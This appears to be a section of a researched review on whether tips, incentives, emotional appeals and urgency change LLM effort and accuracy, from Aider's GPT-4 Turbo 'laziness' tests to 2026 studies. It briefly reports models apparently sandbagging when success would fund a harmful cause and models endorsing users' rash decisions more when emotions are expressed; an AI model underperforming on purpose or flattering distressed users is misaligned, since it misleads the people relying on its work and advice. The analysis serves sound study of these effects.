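By this time, users were sharing prompts that were supposed to get complete code out of GPT-4 Turbo. Gauthier combined several of them into a prompt in which the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and feared "truncated code trauma". It lowered the scores with both edit formats. Prompts about being tireless and diligent also did much worse than switching to unified diffs.

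Gauthier does not say how far the scores fell. The prompt combined four appeals, so the result cannot show which did harm or whether any would have helped on its own. It also does not show that the model left out more code, because Gauthier gives no count of lazy comments for these runs and the added text could have lowered the scores by causing more faulty edits. The result is still evidence against using this prompt in Aider.

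### The 2024 versions of GPT-4 Turbo

In January 2024 OpenAI released the GPT-4 Turbo model that it had intended to be less lazy. Gauthier tested it and reached the opposite conclusion in Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. The new model did better than the November one with search/replace blocks but worse with unified diffs, which remained the better format for both. The leaderboard gives these scores for unified diffs:

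| GPT-4 Turbo model | Tasks completed correctly | Edit format used correctly |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| April 2024 | 34.1% | 30.7% |

The November model scores 50.6% here, but the original post gives 61% for the same model and format. The difference is about nine tasks, more than the entire drop in tasks with lazy comments. Gauthier does not explain the discrepancy.

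The January model used the format correctly more often than the November model but completed fewer tasks, so malformed edits do not seem to explain its lower score. It may have left out more code, as Gauthier's title implies, but a correctly formatted edit can also damage a file, and Gauthier did not publish the number of lazy comments. The January model also did better with search/replace blocks, which makes it hard to call it lazier in general. Neither result is much evidence about ordinary ChatGPT users, who were not asking for edits in either format.

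The April model, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, scored 34%. In Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, Gauthier called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin". The leaderboard supports this only against the November model; the January model scored slightly lower than the April one. On the older Exercism benchmark, the April model scored 62%, against 63–66% for other GPT-4 models. Gauthier thought this difference was probably not statistically significant. Gauthier kept the November model as Aider's default.

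### What happened to the benchmark

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Gauthier last updated the refactoring leaderboard on 12 April 2025, and the newest model on it, the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is also in first place, with 92.1%. It failed only seven of the 89 tasks, so the benchmark could show little difference between stronger models.

Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes Aider's current standard benchmark, a set of 225 difficult Exercism problems in six programming languages. Its reports list lazy comments and malformed edits separately, which makes them easier to interpret than a single score. On Aider's 2025 leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no lazy comments, though o4-mini produced 24 malformed responses. A few systems left placeholders, including a pair of Qwen models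 that produced eight lazy comments.

The zeros are limited evidence of progress, because GPT-4 Turbo was also seldom lazy on Exercism problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 92.1% is more convincing because it comes from tasks that Gauthier designed to provoke omissions.

Newer refactoring tests are much harder. TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new refactoring leaderboard* describes one from May 2026 in which models must change several files in large projects and keep the existing tests passing. Running those tests can expose broken behaviour that Aider's node count would miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ranked first with Opus 4.7.

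Unified diffs have not been the best format for every model. *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026) compared edit formats and found that unified diffs scored slightly lower than search and replace, with 52.4 against 55.6 in one test and 64.0 against 65.8 in another. Unified diffs also used more tokens than writing out the whole file, because the model had to include both the old code and the new.

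## Promising the model money

Gauthier's unsuccessful prompt for Aider included a $2,000 tip. The idea had started with a joke that the programmer Theia Vogel, who posts on X as voooooogel, made on 28 November 2023 about ChatGPT asking for a tip after checking some code. Another user wondered whether offering one would get better answers, so Vogel tried it.

A promised tip is an incentive prompt, meaning text that promises a reward or threatens a penalty that nobody will pay or impose. Incentive prompts are easy to test because the researcher only has to add a sentence to a task.

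### Five answers for each tip

Vogel asked ChatGPT to write a convnet, a type of neural network often used on images, with the PyTorch library. Vogel also either told it there would be no tip or offered $20 or $200 for a perfect solution. Mauran reports in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that Vogel repeated the experiment five times. The answers were 11% longer than average with the $200 tip, 6% longer with the $20 tip and 2% shorter when Vogel refused to tip.

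Length was all that Vogel measured, so the title of Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* goes too far. Five answers per condition is also very few. Lynch's winter break test, which also used a GPT-4 model and a coding task, gives a rough idea of how much such answers vary. The standard deviation there was about 15% of the average length. If Vogel's answers varied as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages of five would be

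15% × √(2 / 5) ≈ 9%

The gap between the $200 and no-tip answers was 13 percentage points, or about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six.

Vogel had expected some effect in a model fresh from pre-training, because longer answers probably tend to follow offers of tips in text from places like bitcoin forums. Vogel was surprised that the association had survived the later training on human feedback. This explanation relies only on a pattern in the training text and doesn't require ChatGPT to want money.

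### Larger tests in 2024

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, ran a much larger test, inspired by Vogel's post. They used 11 tasks with 11,000 questions in total, most of which asked the model to pick a label. For example, the model had to say whether a film review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. They gave the questions to GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 at temperature 0, and compared these endings:

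| Added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $10 tip | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| $100 tip | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest Llama's accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when it was promised a $1 or $10 tip. But it also rose by nearly eight when Salinas and Morstatter rephrased the question as a command, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with money. The largest Llama's accuracy fell with every tip, and fell further as the tip grew. GPT-3.5's accuracy with any of the tips was within 0.3 points of its accuracy when the prompt ended in "Thank you".

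Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are less sensitive to irrelevant text. GPT-3.5's results fit that, but the 70B Llama lost 8.1 points with the $1,000 tip, while the 13B model lost 5.7. Labelling gives a model little opportunity to leave work out, so these results don't show whether a tip would have made GPT-4 Turbo finish a program.

In *chatgpt tips analysis* (2024), the data scientist Max Woolf asked GPT-3.5 for stories exactly 200 characters long, a target the model could not reach just by writing more. Woolf generated 100 stories with each incentive. The rewards included tips of $500 and $1,000, a $100,000 bonus, world peace and Taylor Swift tickets, and the penalties included fines and death. Woolf scored each set of stories by its mean squared error, the average of (length − 200)². A story of 250 characters has a squared error of 2,500 and one of 300 has 10,000, so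 a few very long stories can dominate the score.

The $500 tip and the $100,000 bonus both reduced the error, but the stories written for a $1,000 tip were much longer on average. Most of the statistical tests showed no clear difference from stories written without an incentive. A few showed one, but Woolf had tried so many prompts that some were likely to pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

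Woolf then had GPT-4 Turbo write one news article for each of 100 combinations of rewards and penalties, including none, and had GPT-4 rate them. The highest-rated article came from a prompt that promised to make the model's mother proud and threatened to fire it. Both incentives had done badly in the length test. Another of the top articles came from a prompt with no incentive. One article per combination was too few to tell a good prompt from a lucky answer. Woolf, who had expected tips to work, called the results inconclusive.

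### A bonus for correct answers

The best evidence on money and accuracy comes from newer models. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) studied eight "real-effort tasks", which economists use to measure how hard people work. The tasks included adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid, copying distorted text and solving small Sudoku puzzles. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people in online experiments could get a chat model to do these tasks for them, but they also tested whether the models would respond to pay.

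They gave the tasks to 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One prompt promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another said there would be no payment. They wrote two versions of each. The second version also told the model that it was a human participant in an academic experiment. A fifth, neutral prompt mentioned neither money nor a human role, and the models got 68.5% of the answers right with it. The other four gave these results:

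| | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| "Human participant" prompt | 68.6% | 68.6% |

Each model did each task 20 times with each prompt, which makes 3,680 answers per prompt. If every answer had the same 68.5% chance of being right, the standard error of the difference between two prompts would be

√(2 × 0.685 × 0.315 / 3,680) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. This overstates the uncertainty, because some tasks are easy for every model and others hard for most of them, whatever the prompt. Belotti and colleagues allow for this with a regression that measures effects in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The regression puts the gap between the two standard prompts at 0.045 with a standard error of 0.07. Since 0.045 in log-odds corresponds to 0.5 percentage points here, 0.07 corresponds to about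 0.8.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the bonus with the standard prompt therefore runs from about −1.0 to +2.0 points. Averaging the two comparisons in the table gives an effect of about 0.25 points, with an interval from −0.8 to +1.3. Across these models and tasks, promising a bonus changed average accuracy very little, if at all. The published tables of p-values contain mistakes, including several impossible values above 1, but the regression's estimates match the raw accuracies, so this conclusion holds.

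The results for any one model are much less precise. With 160 answers per prompt, the margin of error for a single model is about seven points either way, so a five-point gain could easily go unnoticed. Belotti and colleagues looked for gains in individual models and found no pattern. A model that did better with the bonus on one task often did worse on another.

The design also made extra effort hard to detect. Belotti and colleagues set reasoning effort to high where they could, but allowed only 2,048 output tokens, including the reasoning, and marked any longer response wrong. If the bonus had led a model to check its Sudoku more carefully, the checking could have used up the tokens it needed to answer.

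An answer also had to match the solution exactly, so a Sudoku with one wrong digit scored the same as a blank one. On four of the eight tasks, accuracy with the neutral prompt was already between 90% and 100%, which left little room for improvement. Belotti and colleagues report token use only for the neutral prompt, so we don't know whether the bonus made the models write or reason more.

### Betting with invented money

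A small pilot study seems to suggest the opposite. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six other models had answered 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The models made these predictions both without betting and with a starting balance of a million "LLMCoin" to bet on each one. Accuracy was 79.1% without betting and 81.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .089).

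Each condition had 5,400 predictions, but these came from only nine runs, and predictions within a run are not independent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the nine runs, is about −0.4 to +5.2 points. It includes both no effect and a useful gain, so the result is inconclusive.

The two conditions also differed in more than the reward, which a larger sample would not have fixed. One prompt described the model as a careful forecaster and told it to make as many correct predictions as possible. The other described it as an expert gambler and told it to maximise its winnings. In the gambling condition, the model also had to choose how much to bet and was shown its balance after each of the first three rounds of 25 questions.

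In the first round, before any feedback, the betting models scored lower, at 75.3% against 79.4%. They were ahead in every later round and finished at 87.2% against 82.3%. If the promise of coins had itself produced more effort, some benefit should have appeared in the first round.

The later gains may just reflect a better strategy. Four of the six models whose answers were being predicted got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. A predictor that always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have scored 86.2%, well above the average in either condition. The betting models moved towards this rule, predicting success for the two weak models about 30% of the time, compared with 48% in the control condition.

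### Ten ways to introduce a task

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,305 open-ended tasks, which give a model more freedom to do a little or a lot. The tasks included programming, stories, brainstorming and summaries. They ran each task on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, once with no introduction and once with each of ten short introductions. All five models were old when the study came out in March 2026.

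One introduction promised a $1,000 reward and another threatened a loss of money. Others appealed to competition, legacy, purpose or guilt, offered encouragement, or threatened punishment. The remaining two introductions were meant to discourage the model. One called the task meaningless, and the other said it was probably too difficult and there was "no point in trying hard".

GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including completeness, attention to detail, and effort and engagement. The average of the seven served as the measure of quality. In separate sessions, the models read the introduction and the task and rated their own motivation from 1 to 100. These are the averages across the five models:

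| Introduction | Reported motivation | Tokens | Effort rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 541 | 5.56 | 5.41 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 569 | 5.43 | 5.18 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 549 | 5.54 | 5.34 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 534 | 5.58 | 5.39 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 524 | 5.54 | 5.33 |
| $1,000 reward | 82.4 | 523 | 5.42 | 5.22 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 521 | 5.58 | 5.34 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 465 | 5.38 | 5.16 |
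| Legacy | 79.2 | 412 | 5.20 | 5.15 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 411 | 4.96 | 4.87 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 381 | 5.08 | 5.00 |

The two discouraging introductions shortened answers and lowered both effort and quality ratings in all five models. Calling the task meaningless cut the average length by 30%. Nahum and colleagues describe the effects of the other introductions as mixed, which is accurate for length and rated effort but too favorable for quality. None of the ten introductions raised the average quality rating. Of the 50 pairings of a model with an introduction, only Gemini with the introduction about competition showed a statistically significant gain in quality.

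The $1,000 reward lowered the quality rating of all five models, though the average drop was only 0.19 points on the seven-point scale. Its effect on length varied, with Gemini's answers becoming 9% longer, GPT-4o's 10% shorter and Llama's 14% shorter. The threatened loss made GPT-4o's answers 17% longer, but their quality rating fell from 5.77 to 5.64. Nahum and colleagues write that this threat consistently increased length, but in their table Llama's answers got 8% shorter under it.

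These results help reconcile Vogel's longer answers with the flat accuracy in the bonus experiment. An incentive prompt can make an answer longer without improving it, and extra explanation does not raise the score on a task that requires one exact number or string.

The ratings need some caution. The judge was one of the five models being tested, and its instructions reserved the top effort score for an exceptionally detailed and thorough answer. A longer answer could therefore get a higher effort rating without being more useful. The experiment also capped answers at 1,000 tokens. Gemini's answers averaged 761 tokens without an introduction and 830 with the reward, so some of the longer ones may have lost their endings. That could explain why the reward raised Gemini's effort rating but lowered its quality rating.

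### Does reported motivation cause better work?

Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation is a coherent construct that organises the models' behaviour. Part of their evidence is that models did better on tasks they reported more motivation for. The average correlation between reported motivation and quality was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A correlation like this can arise without one thing causing the other, because the nature of a task can explain both the low reported motivation and the poor answer. Some of the tasks were repetitive, illegal or physically impossible for a chat model. For example, a model reported little motivation to count from 1 to 1 billion and called the task repetitive and time-intensive, but it couldn't have finished within 1,000 tokens however motivated it was. The category of a task alone accounted for 68% of the variation in reported motivation.

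The introductions provide a better test, because they changed reported motivation while the tasks stayed the same. Introductions that raised reported motivation did not always raise quality. The threat of punishment increased average reported motivation from 75 to 87 but led to the lowest quality rating. GPT-4o reported more motivation after reading that there was no point in trying hard, 85.8 against 81.6, yet it wrote shorter and worse answers. The introductions clearly affected the work, but these cases make it unlikely that they did so mainly through whatever the reports measure.

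The offer of money strongly affected which task the models chose, but it did not make them do the task better. When Nahum and colleagues offered two tasks and attached the $1,000 to one of them, the models picked that one 81% of the time. They picked a task described as futile only 12.5% of the time.

### Rewards that models say they prefer

Money may be the wrong reward for a chat model. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes. Each model's answers were consistent enough to rank the outcomes by preference and to predict, with 94% accuracy on average, choices that the researchers had held back. Saving 60 people, for example, ranked near the top and saving one cockroach near the bottom.

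The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of three other models compared the two entries without knowing which reward applied to each. Excluding ties, the entry with the preferred reward won 51.2% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, a range that includes an even split. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

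A plain request for more effort did work. Zhou and Ackerman kept the competition and a single reward, healthcare at a children's hospital, and added a passage about how important it was to do well. Entries written with this passage won 76.8% of the time. They were also longer, by an average of 66 words in the incident reports, so the judges may have partly rewarded length. In translation, where there is less to add, they still won 61.8% of the time, so length probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

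When success would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging. The models may have written badly so that the harmful cause would lose, but we can't tell from a win rate, because unpleasant text in the prompt could also have made the writing worse without any such aim.

Rewards may matter more in longer tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task with many steps led to a donation, the models' persistence depended on who would receive it. A model working through such a task has repeated chances to stop, unlike a model writing one essay, so the essay results don't settle whether a reward can keep a model working.

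### Why effort is easier to lower than to raise

In the experiment with ten introductions, the largest average increase in length was 5% and the largest decrease was 30%. One possible reason is that developers already train chat models to be helpful. An ordinary request would then get close to the most thorough answer the model usually gives, leaving more room for an introduction to shorten the answer than to lengthen it.

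The wording of the prompts offers a simpler explanation. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard comes close to asking for less work, and a model that follows instructions may just be complying. A promise of $1,000 contains no instruction about what to do differently. This would also explain why directly asking for effort worked when offering rewards didn't. Measured by win rates, the direct request improved the writing more than the harmful outcomes damaged it, so the asymmetry applies only to indirect framings.

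The introductions about legacy and punishment, which were meant to motivate the models, also shortened answers by about 24% each. Any unrelated text before a task, encouraging or not, may distract a model or change the kind of answer that seems to fit.

### Do models always make a maximum effort?

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by saying that language models "have no effort margin to adjust". They argue that a model's design fixes the computation for each query, that the wording of the prompt doesn't change the procedure, and that the model therefore always makes its maximum effort.

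This is roughly true of a single token, but not of a whole answer, because the number of tokens can vary. Belotti and colleagues themselves chose a high reasoning effort setting, which would make no difference if effort were always at its maximum. The shorter answers to "meaningless" tasks show that a prompt can reduce the amount of work, but models might still do their best by default. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment rules that out, because a prompt that directly asked for effort produced better writing than the same prompt without the request.

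Training seems to determine which words have this effect. In *e1* (2025), researchers trained a small model to match the amount of its reasoning to an effort number in the prompt. Higher numbers then led to more tokens and more correct answers. When they instead trained the model with a small fixed penalty for length, changing the number had no such effect.

Developers have good reason to train models to respond to requests for a thorough answer, but little reason to train them to reason longer for a $200 tip than for a $20 one. A model whose answers don't improve when it is promised a tip may therefore still do better when the user asks directly for more work.

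## Emotional appeals and urgency

Users have also tried telling chat models how much a task matters to them or how little time they have, as Gauthier's failed prompt for Aider did. Such appeals could affect whether an answer is right, how much of the task it covers, or how readily the model agrees with the user. Complaints about low effort usually concern missing work, but most experiments with emotional appeals have measured accuracy.

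### EmotionPrompt

The best-known method is EmotionPrompt, which adds one of 11 sentences to the end of a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career" or "You'd better be sure". In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) based the sentences on psychological theories of how people motivate and control themselves.

Li and colleagues tested the sentences on 45 tasks with six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Of these, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a set of simple exercises such as making a word plural or adding two numbers. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection that was very hard for most models of the time. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

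The scores behind these figures look much less dramatic. The table shows averages across the six models, with the relative gains calculated from them:

| Tasks and prompts | No appeal | Average of 11 sentences | Best of 11 | Gain, average | Gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.2% |
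| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

The reported 115% matches the average of the two best-of-11 gains on BIG-Bench, 17.3% and 213%. The reported 8% is also an average of best-of-11 gains.

### How a small change becomes 115%

A relative gain is the increase divided by the starting score:

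relative gain = (new score − old score) / old score

When the original score is close to zero, a small increase is a large percentage gain. On BIG-Bench, 0 stands for random guessing and 100 for a human expert. With the machine-written prompts, the models started at 2.39, so an increase of 5.08 points counts as 213%. The same increase from a score of 50 would count as 10%. With the human-written prompts, the average appeal raised Llama 2's score from 0.06 to 1.56, a relative gain of 2,500%, but the model still did little better than guessing.

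The machine-written prompts, which a language model proposed and an automatic search selected, also worked poorly. ChatGPT scored 5.12 with them and 20.10 with the human-written prompts. Adding the best appeals raised the 5.12 to 18.00, still below its score with the human-written prompts and no appeal.

Taking the best of 11 sentences inflates the gain further, because the highest of 11 scores is likely to beat the original prompt's single score by chance. Suppose none of the sentences had any effect, and chance alone gave their scores a standard deviation of two points. The average of the 11 would be about the same as the original score, but the best would be about 3.2 points higher. The actual gap between the average and the best in the first row of the table is 3.3 points.

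A fair test would choose the sentence on one set of tasks and measure it on another. The results suggest that a sentence chosen this way would have done poorly on the second set. The sentence about the user's career did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench. The best prompt on BIG-Bench was a longer text that included instructions to give a confidence score and briefly explain the reasons for it. Those instructions directly request more work, so the prompt's success may have had little to do with emotion.

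With human-written prompts and five worked examples, the average appeal raised the scores of all six models on Instruction Induction. Without the examples, it lowered the scores of three, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96, though Li and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all six.

### Later tests of accuracy

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate the result with six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They checked 750 reasoning questions by hand and added a randomly chosen EmotionPrompt sentence to each one. Accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74).

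Their questions may have been poorly suited to detecting extra effort, though. When they asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its average answer grew from 531 to 931 characters, but its accuracy hardly changed. If more reasoning doesn't improve accuracy on these questions, an appeal that produced more reasoning wouldn't improve it either.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of emotional prompts so far. It covers six benchmarks, on subjects from school mathematics to medicine and everyday social situations. Before each question, the researchers put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One happy sentence was "Oh my god, this makes me so freaking happy!" They ran three models at temperature 0 and compared each answer with the answer to the same question without the added sentence.

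Most of the changes were close to zero. For the mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues give exact figures for four models, whose starting scores were between 93.9% and 95.0%. Adding emotional sentences changed these scores by between -1.8 and +0.45 points. The high starting scores left little room for improvement, but rewording the question itself lowered accuracy much more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

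The effects were largest on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Stronger wording made little difference. On medical exam questions, "I am extremely angry" had much the same effect as "I am angry". Sentences written by graduate students and by GPT-4o gave similar results.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested emotional appeals expressing joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on GPT-4o mini. Without an appeal, the model answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in six of eight comparisons. The largest change was from 91% to 93%, with human-written encouragement. The researchers state that every change was below 2%, although this increase is 2.2% in relative terms. They ran no significance tests, so even the largest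 change may be noise.

Experiments with rude and polite prompts have had similarly mixed results. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) got 84.8% from GPT-4o with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of only two questions out of 50. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared three other models over ten runs each, and very rude prompts generally did worse than neutral or very friendly ones. A later study, also titled *Mind Your Tone* (2026), found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone, though the differences were small. It suggests that the threat may have switched the model into a mode with more reasoning. Counting reasoning tokens under each tone would test this directly.

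### Open-ended work

Open-ended tasks are better than right-or-wrong questions for detecting an effect on effort. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 30 questions with and without an emotional appeal, and 106 people rated the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, truthfulness and responsibility. Ratings were 10.9% higher on average with the appeal, and the answers were worse on only two questions.

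Only five of the 30 questions were tasks like writing a poem or a summary. The other 25 came from sets meant to provoke false or biased answers. GPT-4 wrote one answer with the appeal and one without it for each question. With 106 raters, the study measured the quality of those 60 answers quite precisely, but it gives much weaker evidence of how another 60 would compare. In one of the two failures, the answer written with the appeal only listed the key points, while the answer to the plain prompt also included a concluding summary.

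Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, provide the best evidence in favour of appeals. They asked people to work with GPT-4o on a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill. After the first draft, each person asked for improvements twice, in a tone of praise, anger, blame or neutrality. Four raters who did not know the tone then scored how much the statement had improved, on a scale from 1 to 5:

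| Tone of the follow-up messages | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Praise | 3.70 |

The differences from neutral were statistically significant for praise and anger, but not for blame. The gain from praise was about two thirds of a standard deviation, much larger than any effect in the accuracy tests.

However, the participants wrote their own messages. Someone pretending to be angry may also name more specific faults in the draft, and those details alone could improve the next version. Bernays and colleagues controlled for message length, which only partly addresses this problem. Having every participant send the same request, with only the emotional sentence changed, would separate the two explanations.

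The answers did not differ significantly in length. But the experiment limited each session to 800 tokens, and the requested 400-word statement takes more than 500, which left little room for longer answers.

Li and colleagues also found a case in which an appeal made a model's answers less informative. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark that scores truth and informativeness separately, so an answer that avoids the question can still count as true. When "You'd better be sure" was added to the prompt, the small model Vicuna's share of true answers rose from 77% to 99%, but its share of informative answers fell from 32% to zero. ChatGPT improved on both measures with the same sentence.

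None of these experiments counted placeholders or omitted items, so it is still unknown whether an emotional appeal makes a current model more likely to finish a long program or list.

### Urgency and deadlines

Researchers have tested urgency much less than emotion, and have rarely tested a real deadline. In the most direct experiment, Wang, Bai and colleagues (*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, 2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without a line such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" Each model answered every question five times in each condition.

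Urgency mostly made the answers shorter, as expected from a line that asks for a quick answer. Token use fell by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets.

On GPQA, all six models scored higher when the user was in a hurry, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. (Wang and colleagues count five, apparently because their table swaps two of the sixth model's percentages.) The set has only 198 questions, so chance could explain any one of these gains. But all six models would move in the same direction by chance only about one time in 32. Wang and colleagues suggest that urgency steers models away from unnecessary reasoning. That explanation doesn't fit the model with the largest gain, a version of Llama trained to reason, which used only 0.8% fewer tokens.

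In a second experiment, the models had to find a bomb on a grid before it exploded, and every token of reasoning used up time. Two of the four models wrote noticeably less at each step as time ran out. One of the other two was already brief and hardly changed.

Two studies of urgency in programming prompts had opposite results. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 164 short Python problems. The share that GPT-4o mini solved rose from 73.8% to 82.9% with a message about a production outage that could get the user fired. GPT-4o's share rose from 79.3% to 87.8% with a milder message that also asked for thoroughness and accuracy. The newer GPT-4.1 models' scores hardly changed on average.

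GPT-4o mini solved 15 more problems, a large gain for one added message, but the gain shrank to 3.6 points when Jadhav and colleagues averaged over prompts with different output formats and roles for the model. The plain prompt may also have put the models at a disadvantage. One reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and at least 77% with every other prompt. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this gap to the way o3-mini reasons before it answers, but a problem with extracting code from its answers to the plain prompt could produce the same pattern, much as the code fences did in the 2023 drift study.

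Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 180,000 answers from five open models. They wrote prompts based on eight tactics that people use to influence each other at work, including flattery, rational argument and pressure. The pressure prompts tended to produce code that was less correct and less secure. The models, tasks and wording all differ from those of Jadhav and colleagues, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the opposite result.

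*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested actual time limits in negotiations between models. A reminder at every turn to "act with urgency" led to more deals than a countdown in seconds did. This shows that urgent wording can get a model to settle sooner, but not necessarily to work harder.

### Agreement with the user

Emotion has a clearer effect on how agreeable models are. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4o mini give feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional sentence in the prompt, and then pick the more positive of the two responses. It picked the response to the emotional prompt 61–73% of the time when the sentence was encouragement written by the model, and 22–27% of the time when the sentence expressed insecurity. If emotion had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Encouragement written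 by people had no consistent effect. The same model wrote many of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so the results may not apply to other models.

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on six newer models in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. They simulated users who were about to make a rash decision, such as quitting a job to write full-time with six months of savings. They kept the facts and the number of messages the same, but in one version the user also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. With the emotional version, the models' support for the decision rose from 18.6 to 31.5 on a 100-point scale.

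The increase was statistically significant for five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also seemed unaffected at first, because technical faults left many of their answers empty or cut off. The effect appeared once Shin and colleagues fixed the settings and collected the answers again.

Users who want more thorough work have reason to be cautious about emotional appeals. A user who describes how much depends on a business plan may get a more favourable review and could easily mistake it for a better one.

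### Can anyone predict which questions gain?

An appeal that helps with some questions and hurts with others can have a small average effect. Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit this with a system called EmotionRL, which chooses an emotion for each question. They first ran a model on training questions with all six emotions and recorded which answers were right. Then they trained a small neural network to pick the emotion most likely to work for a given question. On new questions from five benchmarks, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average result from using one emotion for every question, and often better.

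This comparison is weak because some of the fixed emotions lowered accuracy, and EmotionRL only had to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues also report more reliable gains over using no emotion, which is a more useful result. But they did not give the system a choice of six neutral sentences. Changing the date in a prompt also flips some answers, so a system that learned to choose among dates might do just as well. If it did, the emotion would not matter.

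The case for emotional appeals is strongest for older models and for open-ended writing. On average, EmotionPrompt sentences raised Vicuna's score on Instruction Induction from 44.91 to 50.56, and praise seemed to help GPT-4o improve a public statement. A user improving a draft loses little by trying a sentence of encouragement, if they can judge the result.

A user who can't check the answer to a question has no good way to know in advance whether an emotional appeal will help. The best emotion varies with the model and the task, and EmotionRL needed training questions with known answers to choose emotions. Anyone who has such questions can also use them to test a plain request for more careful work, which did well in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition.

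## Requests for very long answers

When a user asks for a set number of words, any shortfall is easy to measure. A short answer may result from low effort, but the model may also be unable to write at length, miscount its words or reach a token limit. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations using long essays, stories and puzzles whose solutions take hundreds of moves.

### How LIFEBench scores length

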